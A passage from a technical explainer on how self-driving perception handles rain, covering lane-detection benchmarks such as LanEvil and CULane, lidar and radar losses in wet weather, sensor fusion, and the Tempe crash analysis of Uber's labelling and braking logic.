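HSDF-Lane estimates the height of the road instead. For each square of the map, it samples points at several heights and looks up the image features at the pixel where each point would appear. The network then estimates how far each point lies above or below the road surface, and the points nearest the surface contribute most to the map. This corrects the geometry, but a streak that the network mistakes for paint still appears on the map as a lane line.

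A network can merge the views from several cameras into one local map of lane lines, road edges and crossings. A side camera may still show the kerb when the forward camera faces a low sun. Overlapping views could also help distinguish paint from reflections, because paint stays in one place on the road while a reflection shifts with the viewpoint. But the merged map depends on every camera. According to *SafeMap* (2025), an earlier benchmark found that sensor failures can severely degrade such maps.

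### How memory hides and prolongs errors

Nearly all practical systems combine the current image with earlier ones. Michalke and colleagues simply averaged the last three frames, about a fifth of a second, so that the windscreen wiper would not interrupt the lane. A common alternative is a running average:

New estimate = α × current measurement + (1 − α) × previous estimate

With α = 0.2 and 15 frames a second, a streak that shifts the measured line by 1 m for a single frame moves the estimate by only 0.2 m. If the streak lasts a full second, the estimate moves by 0.96 m. After the streak disappears, the estimate takes 11 frames to return to within 0.1 m of the true line, during which a car at 75 mph travels about 25 m.

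A Kalman filter works similarly but adjusts the weight at each step, giving the measurement more weight when its stated uncertainty is low. This helps when the software assigns high uncertainty to a faint line, but it makes the estimate worse when the software assigns low uncertainty to a reflection mistaken for a lane line.

Sultana and colleagues search for each lane line only near its last known position, which blocks sudden jumps but not gradual ones. If the search band extends 10 pixels to each side and the video runs at 24 frames a second, a false line that branches off the real one at a shallow angle, as a tar seam can, may drag the estimate as much as 240 pixels in a second while staying inside the band in every frame.

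Newer networks learn how to use their memory of earlier frames. *SparseLaneSTP* (Pittner, Janai and colleagues, 2026) stores the most confident lane predictions from several past frames, shifts them to account for the car's movement, and learns which ones to use. Its training also penalises lanes that jump away from a running average of earlier predictions. This should help when the car briefly loses sight of the markings, but the network stores a confident error as readily as a correct lane.

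### LanEvil and its successor

To measure the effect of misleading patterns, researchers need pairs of scenes that differ only in those patterns. In *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built such pairs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They created 94 scenes and trained five detectors on 40,000 clean images, one from each family described above (pixels, rows, anchors, key points and curves). The 50,292 test images show scenes with and without one of 14 "environmental illusions", at five levels of severity.

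Averaged over all the detectors, the illusions cost 5.37 points of accuracy and 10.70 points of F1. Averaging the results within each category gives:

| Category | Illusions | Accuracy lost | F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Streetlight, fence, rail, wire | 7.4 | 12.4 |
| Reflection | Sunlight, streetlight, vehicle | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrian, vehicle, bicycle | 2.9 | 6.9 |
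| Road damage | Crack, repair, tyre marks, guard rail | 2.5 | 3.8 |

The paper emphasises accuracy, by which shadows were worst. Reflections were slightly worse by F1. The two measures differ because accuracy counts individual points along a line, and F1 counts whole lines. A point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of its true position, and a line is correct only if more than 85% of its points are correct. If a line's share of correct points falls from 90% to 80%, its accuracy drops by 10 percentage points, but under F1 it becomes both a miss and a false alarm.

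The averages also cover a wide range. The mildest illusions reduced accuracy by 2.61 points and F1 by 7.06, while the most severe reduced accuracy by 19.12 and F1 by 34.10. The overall accuracy loss of 5.37 points is possible only if most of the test images are mild, so it is a poor guide to performance on a badly affected road.

A small drop in F1 doesn't mean a detector is good. GANet, the key-point network, lost the most F1 of the five, falling from 83 to 69, but it was still by far the best with the illusions present. UFLD lost only 8 points, but it started at 32, so its proportional loss was larger than GANet's.

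The successor, LanEvil++, adds two newer anchor-based detectors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* that average losses with these detectors included were almost the same, at 5.27 points of accuracy and 10.49 of F1. Reflections again reduced F1 slightly more than shadows did.

The 2024 team also collected 1,400 real photographs of the 14 illusions and used them to test an anchor-based detector trained on real motorway images. Accuracy fell by 13.55 points for shadows and 12.84 for reflections, almost twice the losses in simulation. But the team chose the photographs to show the illusions, so accuracy should fall less in ordinary driving.

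In further simulations, OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, strayed on damaged road surfaces. Within 2.5 seconds of 92% of the frames, the car deviated by more than 0.285 m, and in one scene with tyre marks it hit a wall. Apollo, a driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in six of eight scenes. OpenPilot's runs started only 5 to 10 metres before the illusion, so it had little time to locate the lane. The tyre marks were dark skid marks, and LanEvil has no category for tracks through standing water.

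### Current scores on hard roads

Most lane detectors report results on CULane, a collection of 133,235 frames from more than 55 hours of driving. *GFSR* (2026) describes its test set, 34,680 images divided into normal driving and eight harder conditions. None of the eight is rain. *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (2026) gives these F1 scores for an improved version of RESA, a segmentation network:

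| CULane category | Share of test images | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27.7% | 92.3 |
| Crowded | 23.4% | 72.7 |
| Night | 20.3% | 70.1 |
| No line | 11.7% | 47.3 |
| Shadow | 2.7% | 76.3 |
| Arrow | 2.6% | 88.9 |
| Curve | 1.2% | 69.3 |

Crossroads make up another 9%. They contain no lane lines to find, so researchers count only the false alarms, 1,679 in this case. The remaining 1.4% or so, fewer than 500 images, show dazzling light, the category closest to glare on a wet road.

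The "no line" score is the most relevant to markings hidden by water. Annotators labelled these images with where the lane should run. RESA scored about half as high on them as on normal roads, and two other segmentation networks in the same comparison scored 48 or lower.

Stronger detectors raise the total, but partly because the usual test is lenient. It draws each line 30 pixels wide and accepts a match if the overlap, divided by the total area the two strips cover, is above 0.5. For parallel lines *d* pixels apart, that ratio is:

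Overlap = (30 − d) / (30 + d)

A line can therefore be 10 pixels off and still count. Raising the requirement to 0.75 cuts the permitted error to about 4 pixels. The best detector in *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (2026) scores 79.09 under the looser rule and 60.86 under the stricter one. Many of the lines accepted under the looser rule are evidently only roughly in the right place.

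OpenLane, a larger collection of about 200,000 frames from Waymo's recordings, has a category for extreme weather. *PoseDriver* (2026) reports an F1 score of 63.6 overall, 58.3 in extreme weather and 61.0 at night. These scores come from an image-based test that counts a predicted lane as correct even if its overlap with the labeled lane is only 0.3. The previous best method scored about 55 in extreme weather.

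The "all roads" and "bad weather" categories contain different roads, so the small gap of five points between them may not reflect weather alone. *ReManNet* (2026) reports that 3D-LaneNet, a 2019 method, scored higher in extreme weather than overall, 47.5 against 44.1, and did worst at intersections. These scores come from a three-dimensional test, so they are not directly comparable with PoseDriver's. Road layout may matter as much as weather, and only paired scenes like LanEvil's can separate the two.

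OpenLane's three-dimensional test accepts a line within 1.5 metres of the labelled one, nearly half the width of a 3.5-metre lane. *Monocular 3D Lane Detection via Structure Uncertainty-Aware Network with Curve-Point Queries* (2025) suggests this may be too loose for safety. The labels also have faults. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) found markings that annotators had traced twice, hidden markings labelled as visible, and labels that changed between consecutive frames. Pittner and colleagues also report noise and outliers, particularly far from the car.

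### Tests with real cars

AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) describes the most widely quoted vehicle test, in which cars with lane-keeping assistance crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 runs (69%) in simulated rain. Engineers drove four 2020 models four times each along a lane about 580 metres long at 45 mph, with a loose grip on the wheel and the wipers at a medium setting.

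The cars performed very differently. The Volkswagen Tiguan left the lane in all four runs and the Toyota RAV4 in two. The Buick Enclave weaved from side to side even on the dry runs, and weaved more with the spray on. The Hyundai Santa Fe kept too far left at first but later drove much as it had in the dry. The RAV4 also left the lane in one dry run, and the key findings give no dry-run figure to compare with the 69%. According to CarPro, a motoring site, the systems gave the driver no warning under the test conditions.

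The engineers wetted only the windscreen, so the test did not measure reflections from wet asphalt. They ran it in daylight and never with a low sun. Den Otter's Delft track test used a watered road and clear windscreens. Neither test combined a wet windscreen with a wet road, as real rain does.

AAA also tested automatic emergency braking by driving cars toward a stationary dummy vehicle. It reports collisions in 17% of runs with spray at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph, compared with zero and 17% without spray. These percentages come from a small number of runs, and the 25 mph figure with spray seems to include two runs that the engineers cancelled to avoid damage. Excluding those, the rate would be 20%, or two collisions in ten runs.

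All the additional collisions involved the RAV4, which hit the dummy in five of its six spray runs, including one at 22 mph, and in none of its eight dry runs. The Hyundai never hit it, and the Buick hit it once with spray and twice without. In one 25 mph run, the RAV4 detected the dummy at the usual distance of about 24 metres but did not brake until it was 7 metres away, instead of the usual 18. The tyres were on dry asphalt, so a loss of grip can't explain the delay. The Tiguan's results are not relevant to the effect of spray, because its braking relied on radar alone and the engineers sprayed only the camera's view.

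### Cleaning the image and training for rain

One remedy is to remove the rain from the image before looking for the lane. Nagavarapu, Abraham and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Through Computer Vision Techniques for Lane Marker Detection*, built a network that does this using a sequence of frames. It improved peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely a cleaned image matches the rain-free original, by an average of 2.3% over existing methods. But that measure counts every pixel equally, including the sky and buildings, so a better score may not mean the software finds more lane lines. Adding a Kalman filter sped up their video processing from 1.67 to 2.72 frames a second, but even at the faster rate, a car going 75 mph travels 12 metres between frames.

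Training a network to erase falling rain from camera images does not by itself teach it to erase a lamp's reflection on the road. Where a drop completely hides a lane marking, the camera does not record the paint, so the network has filled in any paint that appears there in the cleaned image.

There is better evidence for training the lane detector itself on bad weather. In the SnowyLane tests, adding snowy scenes to the training data raised SCNN from 4% to 75% in deep snow, but the training and test images came from the same simulator. LanEvil, by Zhang and colleagues, gives some idea of how well simulated training carries over to real roads. An anchor-based detector trained only on LanEvil's simulated images scored an F1 of 69.3 on CULane, against 76.7 for the same detector trained on CULane itself. Fine-tuning the simulator-trained detector on 100 real images raised its F1 to 74.0.

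The same team tried training the network specifically to resist illusions. In difficult images, they found areas that had strongly influenced the network despite containing no lane marking, then pasted those areas into other training images. This raised accuracy under illusions by 3.76 points on average, and an improved version in the 2026 work by Zhang and colleagues raised it by 4.23. More general ways of altering training images raised it by 1.24.

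Image generators can also add weather to real photographs. *HG-Lane* (2026) reduces a photograph to a sketch of its edges, draws the known lane lines into the sketch, and generates a new version of the scene with rain, snow, fog, night or dusk. The lane lines stay in the same place, so the original labels still apply to the new images. However, the generated reflections may not fall where real water would put them, and a detector trained on these images might learn to ignore the wrong streaks.

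More broadly, lane detectors do worse on roads that look different from the ones they were trained on. *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks* (2026) tested a standard detector, CLRerNet, on a different collection of roads from the one used in training, then swapped the two collections. CLRerNet scored 53% and 65% in these tests, compared with 87% and 96% on familiar roads. A detector built on general-purpose image features, which were left unchanged during lane training, scored 75% and 83% on the unfamiliar roads, but it processed only 1.6 images a second, compared with 161 for CLRerNet.

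### Finding the lane without its markings

A stored map can supply lines that the camera cannot detect. *ReSMap* (2026) instead combines satellite images with images from the car's cameras to build a local map. Its best version scored 54.9 out of 100 on mean average precision, a measure of how many map lines are correct and how many are false. With every camera switched off, the system scored 40.1, nearly matching the 40.3 that MapTracker, a camera-only system, scored with all its cameras working.

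Switching a camera off doesn't test how the system handles the false lines a camera can pick up on a wet road. The system would also have to detect when the camera image is misleading and rely on the satellite image instead. Michalke and colleagues preferred to keep map and camera data separate until a late stage for safety reasons, noting that detailed maps do not exist everywhere and need checking and updating. Any error in the car's estimated position also shifts every line on the map by the same amount.

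Roadside objects avoid the positioning problem, since the car measures them directly. German rural roads have upright posts half a metre outside the edge markings, and Gamerdinger and colleagues used them to reconstruct the lane. Their software detects the posts by camera or lidar and joins successive posts with a smooth curve:

B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²tP₁ + 3(1 − t)t²P₂ + t³P₃

P₀ and P₃ are two neighbouring posts, P₁ and P₂ set the curve's direction at each end, and *t* runs from 0 to 1 along the curve. Moving the curve half a metre inwards gives the edge of the road's outer lane. The number of lanes is the distance between the left and right posts, minus 1 metre, divided by the lane width. For example, posts 8 metres apart with 3.5-metre lanes indicate two lanes.

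In deep simulated snow, this post-based method placed up to 74% of points within 10 cm, compared with 28% for SCNN even after winter training. In summer, SCNN scored 94% and the post-based method at most 58%, so posts make a better backup than a replacement. The comparison needs some caution because SCNN, after winter training, scored only 6% in light snow, where the markings were still visible, which is lower than its score in deep snow. The researchers could extend the curve about 10 metres beyond the last detected post before errors became serious. They did not test rain. Posts would still stand above the water, but they might be harder to detect through a wet windscreen.

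The software can also use the car ahead as a cue, as human drivers do. In Michalke and colleagues' system, the vehicle in front marks the far end of the corridor, and radar returns from crash barriers can give weak evidence of the road's edge. But if the car ahead drifts onto the shoulder or takes an exit, a system that relies on it too heavily will follow, so the software needs at least one independent cue to detect that the car has left the lane.

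## What lidar and radar add in rain, and how they fail

Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so they work in the dark and do not need the brightness contrast that a camera loses on a wet road at dusk. Rain interferes with both, mostly in ways other than blocking the signal.

### How rain weakens a lidar pulse

Raindrops scatter some of a laser pulse out of the beam on its way to an object, and more on its way back. If α is the share lost per metre, the power received from an object at distance *R* is:

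Power in rain = power in dry air × exp(−2αR)

Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, use a formula for α that comes within 25% of measured values:

α = 1.45 × (rain rate in mm/h)^0.64 decibels per kilometre

In heavy rain of 25 mm/h, α is about 11.4 decibels per kilometre, or 0.0026 per metre. An object 100 metres away then returns 59% as much power as in dry air.

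The effect on range is smaller than that may suggest, because the return also weakens with the square of the distance. In the same model, a lidar that can just detect a white surface, reflecting 90% of the light, at 200 metres in dry air has a range of 139 metres in heavy rain. For a dark object that reflects 10%, as a strip of tyre might, the range falls from 67 metres to 57. The tyre's darkness therefore reduces the range far more than the rain does. At 75 mph, a car covers 57 metres in 1.7 seconds.

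Tests broadly suggest that ordinary rain is a modest problem for lidar. In a rain facility, *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* found that a lidar reliably detected a plate 20 metres away that reflected only 3% of the light, even in a downpour of 98 mm/h. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, monitored fixed targets outdoors for two years. Lidar returns weakened during a cloudburst that peaked at 112 mm/h, but were not strongly related to rain rate in lighter rain later that day. The researchers caution that calculated losses may be too high, because drops deflect much of the light only slightly and some of it still reaches the target.

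Fog weakens the return much more than rain does. When visibility in the facility fell to 50 metres, the return from a plate about 15 metres away lost 9.2 decibels, leaving 12% of its power. By the formula above, heavy rain would leave 92% over the same distance.

### False returns from drops and spray

A raindrop close to the lidar can return more light than a real object further away. Suppose the beam widens by 3 mm for every metre it travels. At 5 metres it is 15 mm wide, so a 3 mm drop intercepts 4% of it and reflects about 2% of that. In Kilic and colleagues' model, the echo from this drop is as strong as one from a dark object 50 metres away. If the lidar keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse, it may record a point in mid-air and none on the object. Some lidars record several echoes per pulse, so the software can keep the echoes from both the drop and the object.

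Single drops are fairly easy to discard because they have moved by the next scan. Spray thrown up by tyres is harder because it forms a dense cloud that follows the vehicle and can resemble a solid object in the lane. *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023) provides labels for every lidar point in 16,565 scenes of vehicles on wet surfaces, with almost half as many spray points as vehicle points. A companion dataset, *SemanticSpray++* (2024), shows that the camera often can't help at the same moment because spray blurs the vehicle ahead, the wiper blocks it, or sunlight off the wet surface washes it out.

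### Telling spray from solid objects

One way to tell a solid surface from a cloud of drops is to measure how far the returning pulse has stretched in time. Justia's *Patents Assigned to Waymo LLC* lists a patent on the method, filed in 2019 and granted in 2022. A flat surface facing the lidar returns all parts of the pulse at nearly the same moment, so the echo is about as short as the original. A cloud of drops returns many faint echoes from different depths, which merge into one long echo. Light travels 15 cm and back in a nanosecond, so a cloud one metre deep can stretch the echo by about 7 nanoseconds.

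The software measures an echo's width as the time its strength stays above a threshold. Stronger echoes stay above the threshold longer, whatever the pulse hit, so the software looks up the normal width for that peak strength and compares it with the measured width. If the echo is much longer than normal, the software can classify it as rain, fog or exhaust that the car may drive through.

Sloping surfaces also stretch the pulse, and the road stretches it most. From a roof-mounted lidar 2 metres up, the beam described above would spread over about 2.4 metres of road at a distance of 40 metres, stretching the echo by 16 nanoseconds. The patent uses this to find debris, because a piece of tyre that sticks up from the road should return a shorter echo than the asphalt around it. But a long echo near the ground could be either spray or ordinary road, so the software has to check where the echo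 came from as well as its length.

A patent doesn't show that Waymo's cars use the method or how often it makes mistakes. The dangerous mistake would be to delete a real obstacle as spray, because a method meant to prevent false alarms would then cause a miss. A neural network trained on labelled spray points could be used instead, but it has the same risk.

### Missing road and mirrored ghosts

On a wet road the lidar also loses much of the road surface. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) identifies wetness as the main reason that road points go missing in bad weather. The film of water reflects the laser away from the car, as it does the headlight beams. For a lidar 2 metres above smooth water, the Fresnel equations predict that about 73% of the light is reflected at a point 40 metres ahead. The light that reaches the asphalt loses a similar share on its way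 back out of the water, so at most about 7% of the dry return comes back. The lidar records a point only if this return is stronger than its background noise. Lane markings, which a lidar can otherwise pick out by their brighter returns, may disappear with the asphalt.

A lidar pulse aimed at the wet road 20 metres ahead can bounce up to the back of a car 30 metres ahead, hit it at a height of 1 metre, and return by the same route. The software assumes the pulse travelled in a straight line, so it places a point 30 metres away and 1 metre below the road. Enough of these points form an upside-down ghost of the car. *MirrorGuard* (2026), which studies mirrors that an attacker might place beside a road, explains that these ghosts have coherent shapes and enter the software as ordinary returns.

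Software can discard points below the road if it knows the road's height, but it has fewer road points for estimating that height when the surface is wet. Ghosts from upright surfaces such as shop windows or the side of a lorry are more dangerous, because they can appear at the height of real traffic. Older methods for removing ghosts look for the matching real object in the same scan. According to *Ghost-FWL* (2026), this fails when the lidar is on a moving vehicle, because the real object is often outside its field of view. That seems less of a problem for reflections in the road, where the real car is directly above its ghost. *Ghost-FWL* instead trained a network on the full shape of each returning signal. Most of the ghosts in the training data came from glass, but the network also detected ghosts from water and metal.

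### What radar can and cannot detect

Car radars use radio waves about 4 mm long. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller and hardly disturb these waves, so radar keeps working in fog that would blind a lidar. Raindrops can be nearly as large as the wavelength, so they disturb radar more. Srivastav and Mandal (2023), in *Radars for Autonomous Driving*, modelled both signals over 200 metres and found that rain weakened radar more than lidar, though neither by very much. This result qualifies the usual claim that radar penetrates rain better than lidar.

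The outdoor tests by Smith and colleagues fit that result. The radar return from a target 175 metres away fell by 0.157 decibels for each additional mm/h of rain. At 25 mm/h, that is a loss of 3.9 decibels, close to the 4.0 that the lidar formula gives for the same distance. In the cloudburst, which included some hail, the radar return fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal power, and the target almost vanished from the radar signal.

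Radar's main advantage in rain is that it measures speed directly. It can also detect a vehicle hidden behind another, sometimes seconds before a camera or lidar can. Raindrops produce false echoes, but Srivastav and Mandal point out that most are nearly stationary, so they rarely look like moving traffic. However, a filter that ignores stationary echoes could remove a ramp lying in the lane along with the rain.

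Radar is also poor at shape. The table applies the angular resolutions that Srivastav and Mandal list to an object 50 metres away:

| Sensor | Horizontal resolution | Width at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Older radar, near range | 4° | 3.5 m |
| Older radar, far range | 1.5° | 1.3 m |
| Newer "4D" radar | 1° | 0.9 m |
| Spinning lidar | 0.1° | 0.09 m |

With an angular resolution of 4°, one radar measurement covers an entire lane at 50 metres. The older radars also do not measure height, so a metal ramp, a drain cover and an overhead sign can produce similar echoes. The newer radars do measure height, but their 1° resolution is too coarse to show whether something 50 metres away is 10 cm or 50 cm tall.

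The strength of a radar echo also depends on the object's material. A bus with a metal body returns a strong echo, while a pedestrian returns a weak one. To limit false alarms, the radar normally keeps only echoes that exceed the surrounding noise by a set margin, which can remove weak echoes from real objects. Rubber, wood and cardboard reflect much less than metal, so the echo from a small piece of such debris may never reach the detection software. Lane paint is effectively invisible to radar because it is a thin layer on a surface that already reflects most of the radio waves forwards, and it has no shape that would send them back.

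### Combining the sensors

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detection software, which produces a list of objects. Another program matches the lists and decides which sensor to rely on for each property, for example the camera for the category and the radar for the speed. Engineers can upgrade one sensor's software without changing the rest, which helped make this the standard approach in the early years.

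The drawback of late fusion is that each detector discards its doubtful candidates before the detectors' results are combined. Suppose one patch of lane in 100 contains debris, and camera, lidar and radar each register a faint signal that is five times as likely with debris as without it. One such signal raises the probability of debris to about 5%, but three independent ones raise it to 56%. If every detector drops candidates below 50%, all three signals are discarded before they can be combined.

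Early fusion avoids this by feeding measurements from several sensors into one network, which learns to interpret them together. But Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, note that tightly combined networks are designed on the assumption that every sensor always works, so a failed or degraded one can spoil the joint result. Their design converts each sensor's data to a common form so that the network can rely more on the sensors that still work. *SAMFusion* (2025) adds an infrared camera with its own light source and learns to weight the sensors by distance.

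Any design needs software that can settle disagreements between sensors. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10% of obstacles and each raise two false alarms per 1,000 km, with unrelated errors. If the car brakes when either one reports an obstacle, it misses only 1% of obstacles but has about four false alarms per 1,000 km. If it waits for both to agree, it has almost no false alarms but misses 19% of obstacles. In practice the errors are often related, because some objects, such as a small, dark piece of rubber on a wet road, are difficult for every sensor to detect.

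A better rule accounts for what each sensor should have been able to detect. If the lidar detects something behind a lorry and the radar does not, it is probably not a car, since metal would have returned a strong echo. It could be spray or a cardboard box, and pulse length or a clear camera image might help distinguish the two. Another Waymo patent in Justia's list describes checking sensors against each other by comparing, among other things, the labels they give to the same vehicle.

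### Detection results in bad weather

In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) compared combinations of sensors on K-Radar, a set of Korean road recordings that includes rain, fog and snow. The scores below are for saloon cars only and give average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. A detection is correct if its outline, viewed from above, overlaps the real one by at least half. CRN and L4DR are existing detectors.

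| Detector and sensors | Normal | Fog | Rain | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN: camera, radar | 39.9 | 66.3 | 40.0 | 40.4 |
| CRN: camera, radar, lidar | 71.1 | 87.1 | 67.1 | 49.1 |
| L4DR: lidar, radar | 76.8 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 53.8 |
| L4DR: lidar, radar, camera | 77.0 | 89.4 | 78.4 | 53.2 |
| L4DR: the same, with reliability weighting | 82.0 | 93.9 | 82.6 | 60.4 |

Scores are higher in fog than in normal weather in every row, so the recordings evidently differ in traffic and distance as well as weather. Comparisons within a column are more reliable. In rain, adding lidar to the camera and radar raised CRN's score by 27 points. Adding a camera to L4DR's lidar and radar barely raised the score until the software also estimated which parts of the image it could rely on, which added 4.4 points.

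Park and colleagues also sorted the recordings by how much of the camera's view the weather had blocked. With a clear view, adding the camera in the simple way raised L4DR's score from 77.0 to 81.5. With the view completely blocked, it lowered L4DR's score from 59.0 to 55.6 and a second detector's from 38.8 to 25.4. Reliability weighting removed nearly all of that loss.

Paek and Kong report a higher overall score on K-Radar, 87.2, for their system, which combines all three sensors, but Park and colleagues do not include it in their comparison. Neither result is much evidence of how well these systems would detect a ramp or a strip of tyre, which are smaller than a car and lie much closer to the road. The table also has no camera-only detector, so it is not a direct test of Tesla's approach.

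### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and doesn't fit lidar to its production models. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar a fool's errand, and Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026) contrasts his remark with Waymo's reply. The most familiar argument for using only cameras is that people drive with their eyes, so images must contain enough information. Cameras are also cheap, which matters for a car sold to the public. According to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*, Musk also argued in 2025 that lidar and radar can reduce safety because their data may conflict with the cameras'.

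Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts part of this. In TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, he calls cameras alone a reasonable choice for driver assistance, or for a system meant only to roughly match a human driver. But he argues that the safety of a camera-only system stops improving too early for a car with no driver. He cites a Waymo car that drove itself back to its depot after a branch caught in its wipers and covered a camera lens.

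The K-Radar results partly support Musk's argument about sensor conflict, since they show that an extra sensor can make detection worse when software combines the data badly. But a blocked camera caused the problem, and better software mostly fixed it. Removing lidar and radar would end the conflict, but the camera would still be wrong and the car would have no independent measurement for detecting the error.

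A small grey animal on grey asphalt has very little contrast in a camera image, but a lidar can measure its shape whatever the street lighting. Tesla's side can argue that its cameras capture more than ordinary images show. In early 2026, Musk shared a picture reconstructed from the light reaching a Tesla's cameras as evidence that they work at night and in strong glare. DonanımHaber also reports that he more recently admitted that detecting objects in low light is one of the main obstacles to longer night hours for Tesla's robotaxis.

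Crash rates do not settle whether lidar and radar make self-driving cars safer. TechRadar, citing Electrek, reports that Tesla's robotaxis crash at three times the human rate and that Waymo's cars are 17 times safer than people. But Tesla's figure comes from only 380,000 driverless miles, against Waymo's 220 million, and the companies also differ in software, maps and operating areas. A fairer test would run the same software over the same roads with and without lidar and radar, after training it separately for each set of sensors.

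## How the software handles an object it has no category for

Even if the sensors register the metal ramp clearly, detection software trained on cars, pedestrians and cyclists cannot label it correctly, because none of the software's categories fits. It can give the ramp a wrong label or report nothing.

### Why some category always wins

A closed-set classifier must assign everything it sees to one of a fixed list of trained categories. For each category, the network computes a raw score *z*, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into percentages. With three categories, the share for the first is:

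p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Suppose the network gives the ramp raw scores of 2.0 for car, 1.0 for pedestrian and 0.1 for cyclist. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to about 11.2. Dividing each by that total gives 66% car, 24% pedestrian and 10% cyclist. The shares have to add up to 100% whatever the camera is pointing at, so "66% car" means only that car fits better than the other two.

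Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores, because only the differences between them affect the percentages. Scores of −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9 suggest that no category fits, but they produce the same percentages as 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. A strange object can also get a high percentage for one category. If its shape raises the car score to 9.0 while the others stay at 1.0 and 0.1, softmax gives 99.95% car.

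*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) points out that object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, learn to treat anything unlabeled in their training images as background. If a sofa appears in those images with no box around it, the detector learns to ignore sofas. It then draws no box around a sofa on the road, and the software that uses its output has no sign that anything is missing. A segmentation network has to assign a class to every pixel, so there is always a score to examine.

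### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when the software keeps changing an object's label. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental automated driving system, with a human supervisor at the wheel, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the road was dry and lit by street lamps. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away.

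NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what the software made of her after that:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
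| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history, the record of where it had been. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It had no such prediction for an object labeled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history.

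The woman had been walking steadily across the road for several seconds, but each time the software changed her label, it treated her as a stationary object that had just appeared. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would move along the left lane. Neither prediction had her crossing in front of the car.

Uber had also limited the car's automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could increase by no more than 5 m/s³. With those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at full speed. The software first placed her partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop.

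The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The NTSB reports that Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, the system would sound a warning and slow gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. The supervising operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

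The software was only part of the cause. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture, its poor oversight of operators and its decision to put one person in each test car instead of two.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to use an object's tracking history when predicting its path, and to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. The company told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). This was Uber's own estimate, and its engineers already knew the scene well.

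### Tracking without a name

Another way to avoid the Tempe problem is to track objects without labelling them. The patent *Systems and methods for detecting actors with respect to an autonomous vehicle* (2023) describes two perception systems that run side by side. The primary system labels and tracks objects. The fallback groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and tracks each cluster, whatever the object is.

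The fallback estimates a cluster's motion both by tracking the whole cluster from scan to scan and by combining the speeds of its individual points. In one version, it reports the motion only if the two estimates roughly agree. The software then removes any cluster that duplicates an object the primary system has already found. In Tempe, a fallback like this should have kept recording the woman's sideways movement even as the primary system changed her label.

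The patent allows the fallback to skip points that the primary system has already classified or dismissed as spurious. That saves computing time, but the fallback may never examine a real object that the primary system wrongly dismisses as spray. Small objects also return few points to cluster. With the 0.1° spacing of a typical spinning lidar, a piece of tyre 30 cm wide is only three or four points across at 50 metres, and one or two at 100.

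An occupancy grid does without objects altogether. The software divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that something fills each one. Every measurement updates the odds for a cell:

New odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a cell starts at even odds of being occupied. A lidar return from inside the cell multiplies the odds by 7/3, and a pulse that passes straight through multiplies them by 3/7. Three returns bring the odds to 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. A single return from a raindrop, followed by three pulses that pass through, leaves a probability of 16%. A tyre in the lane therefore shows up as a filled cell within a few scans. Scattered raindrops mostly disappear from the grid, though dense spray may still fill cells.

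The planner can steer around filled cells without knowing what is in them, but it needs more information to judge whether the car could drive over the object. Someone also has to choose how high the probability must be before the car reacts, which again means trading false alarms against misses.

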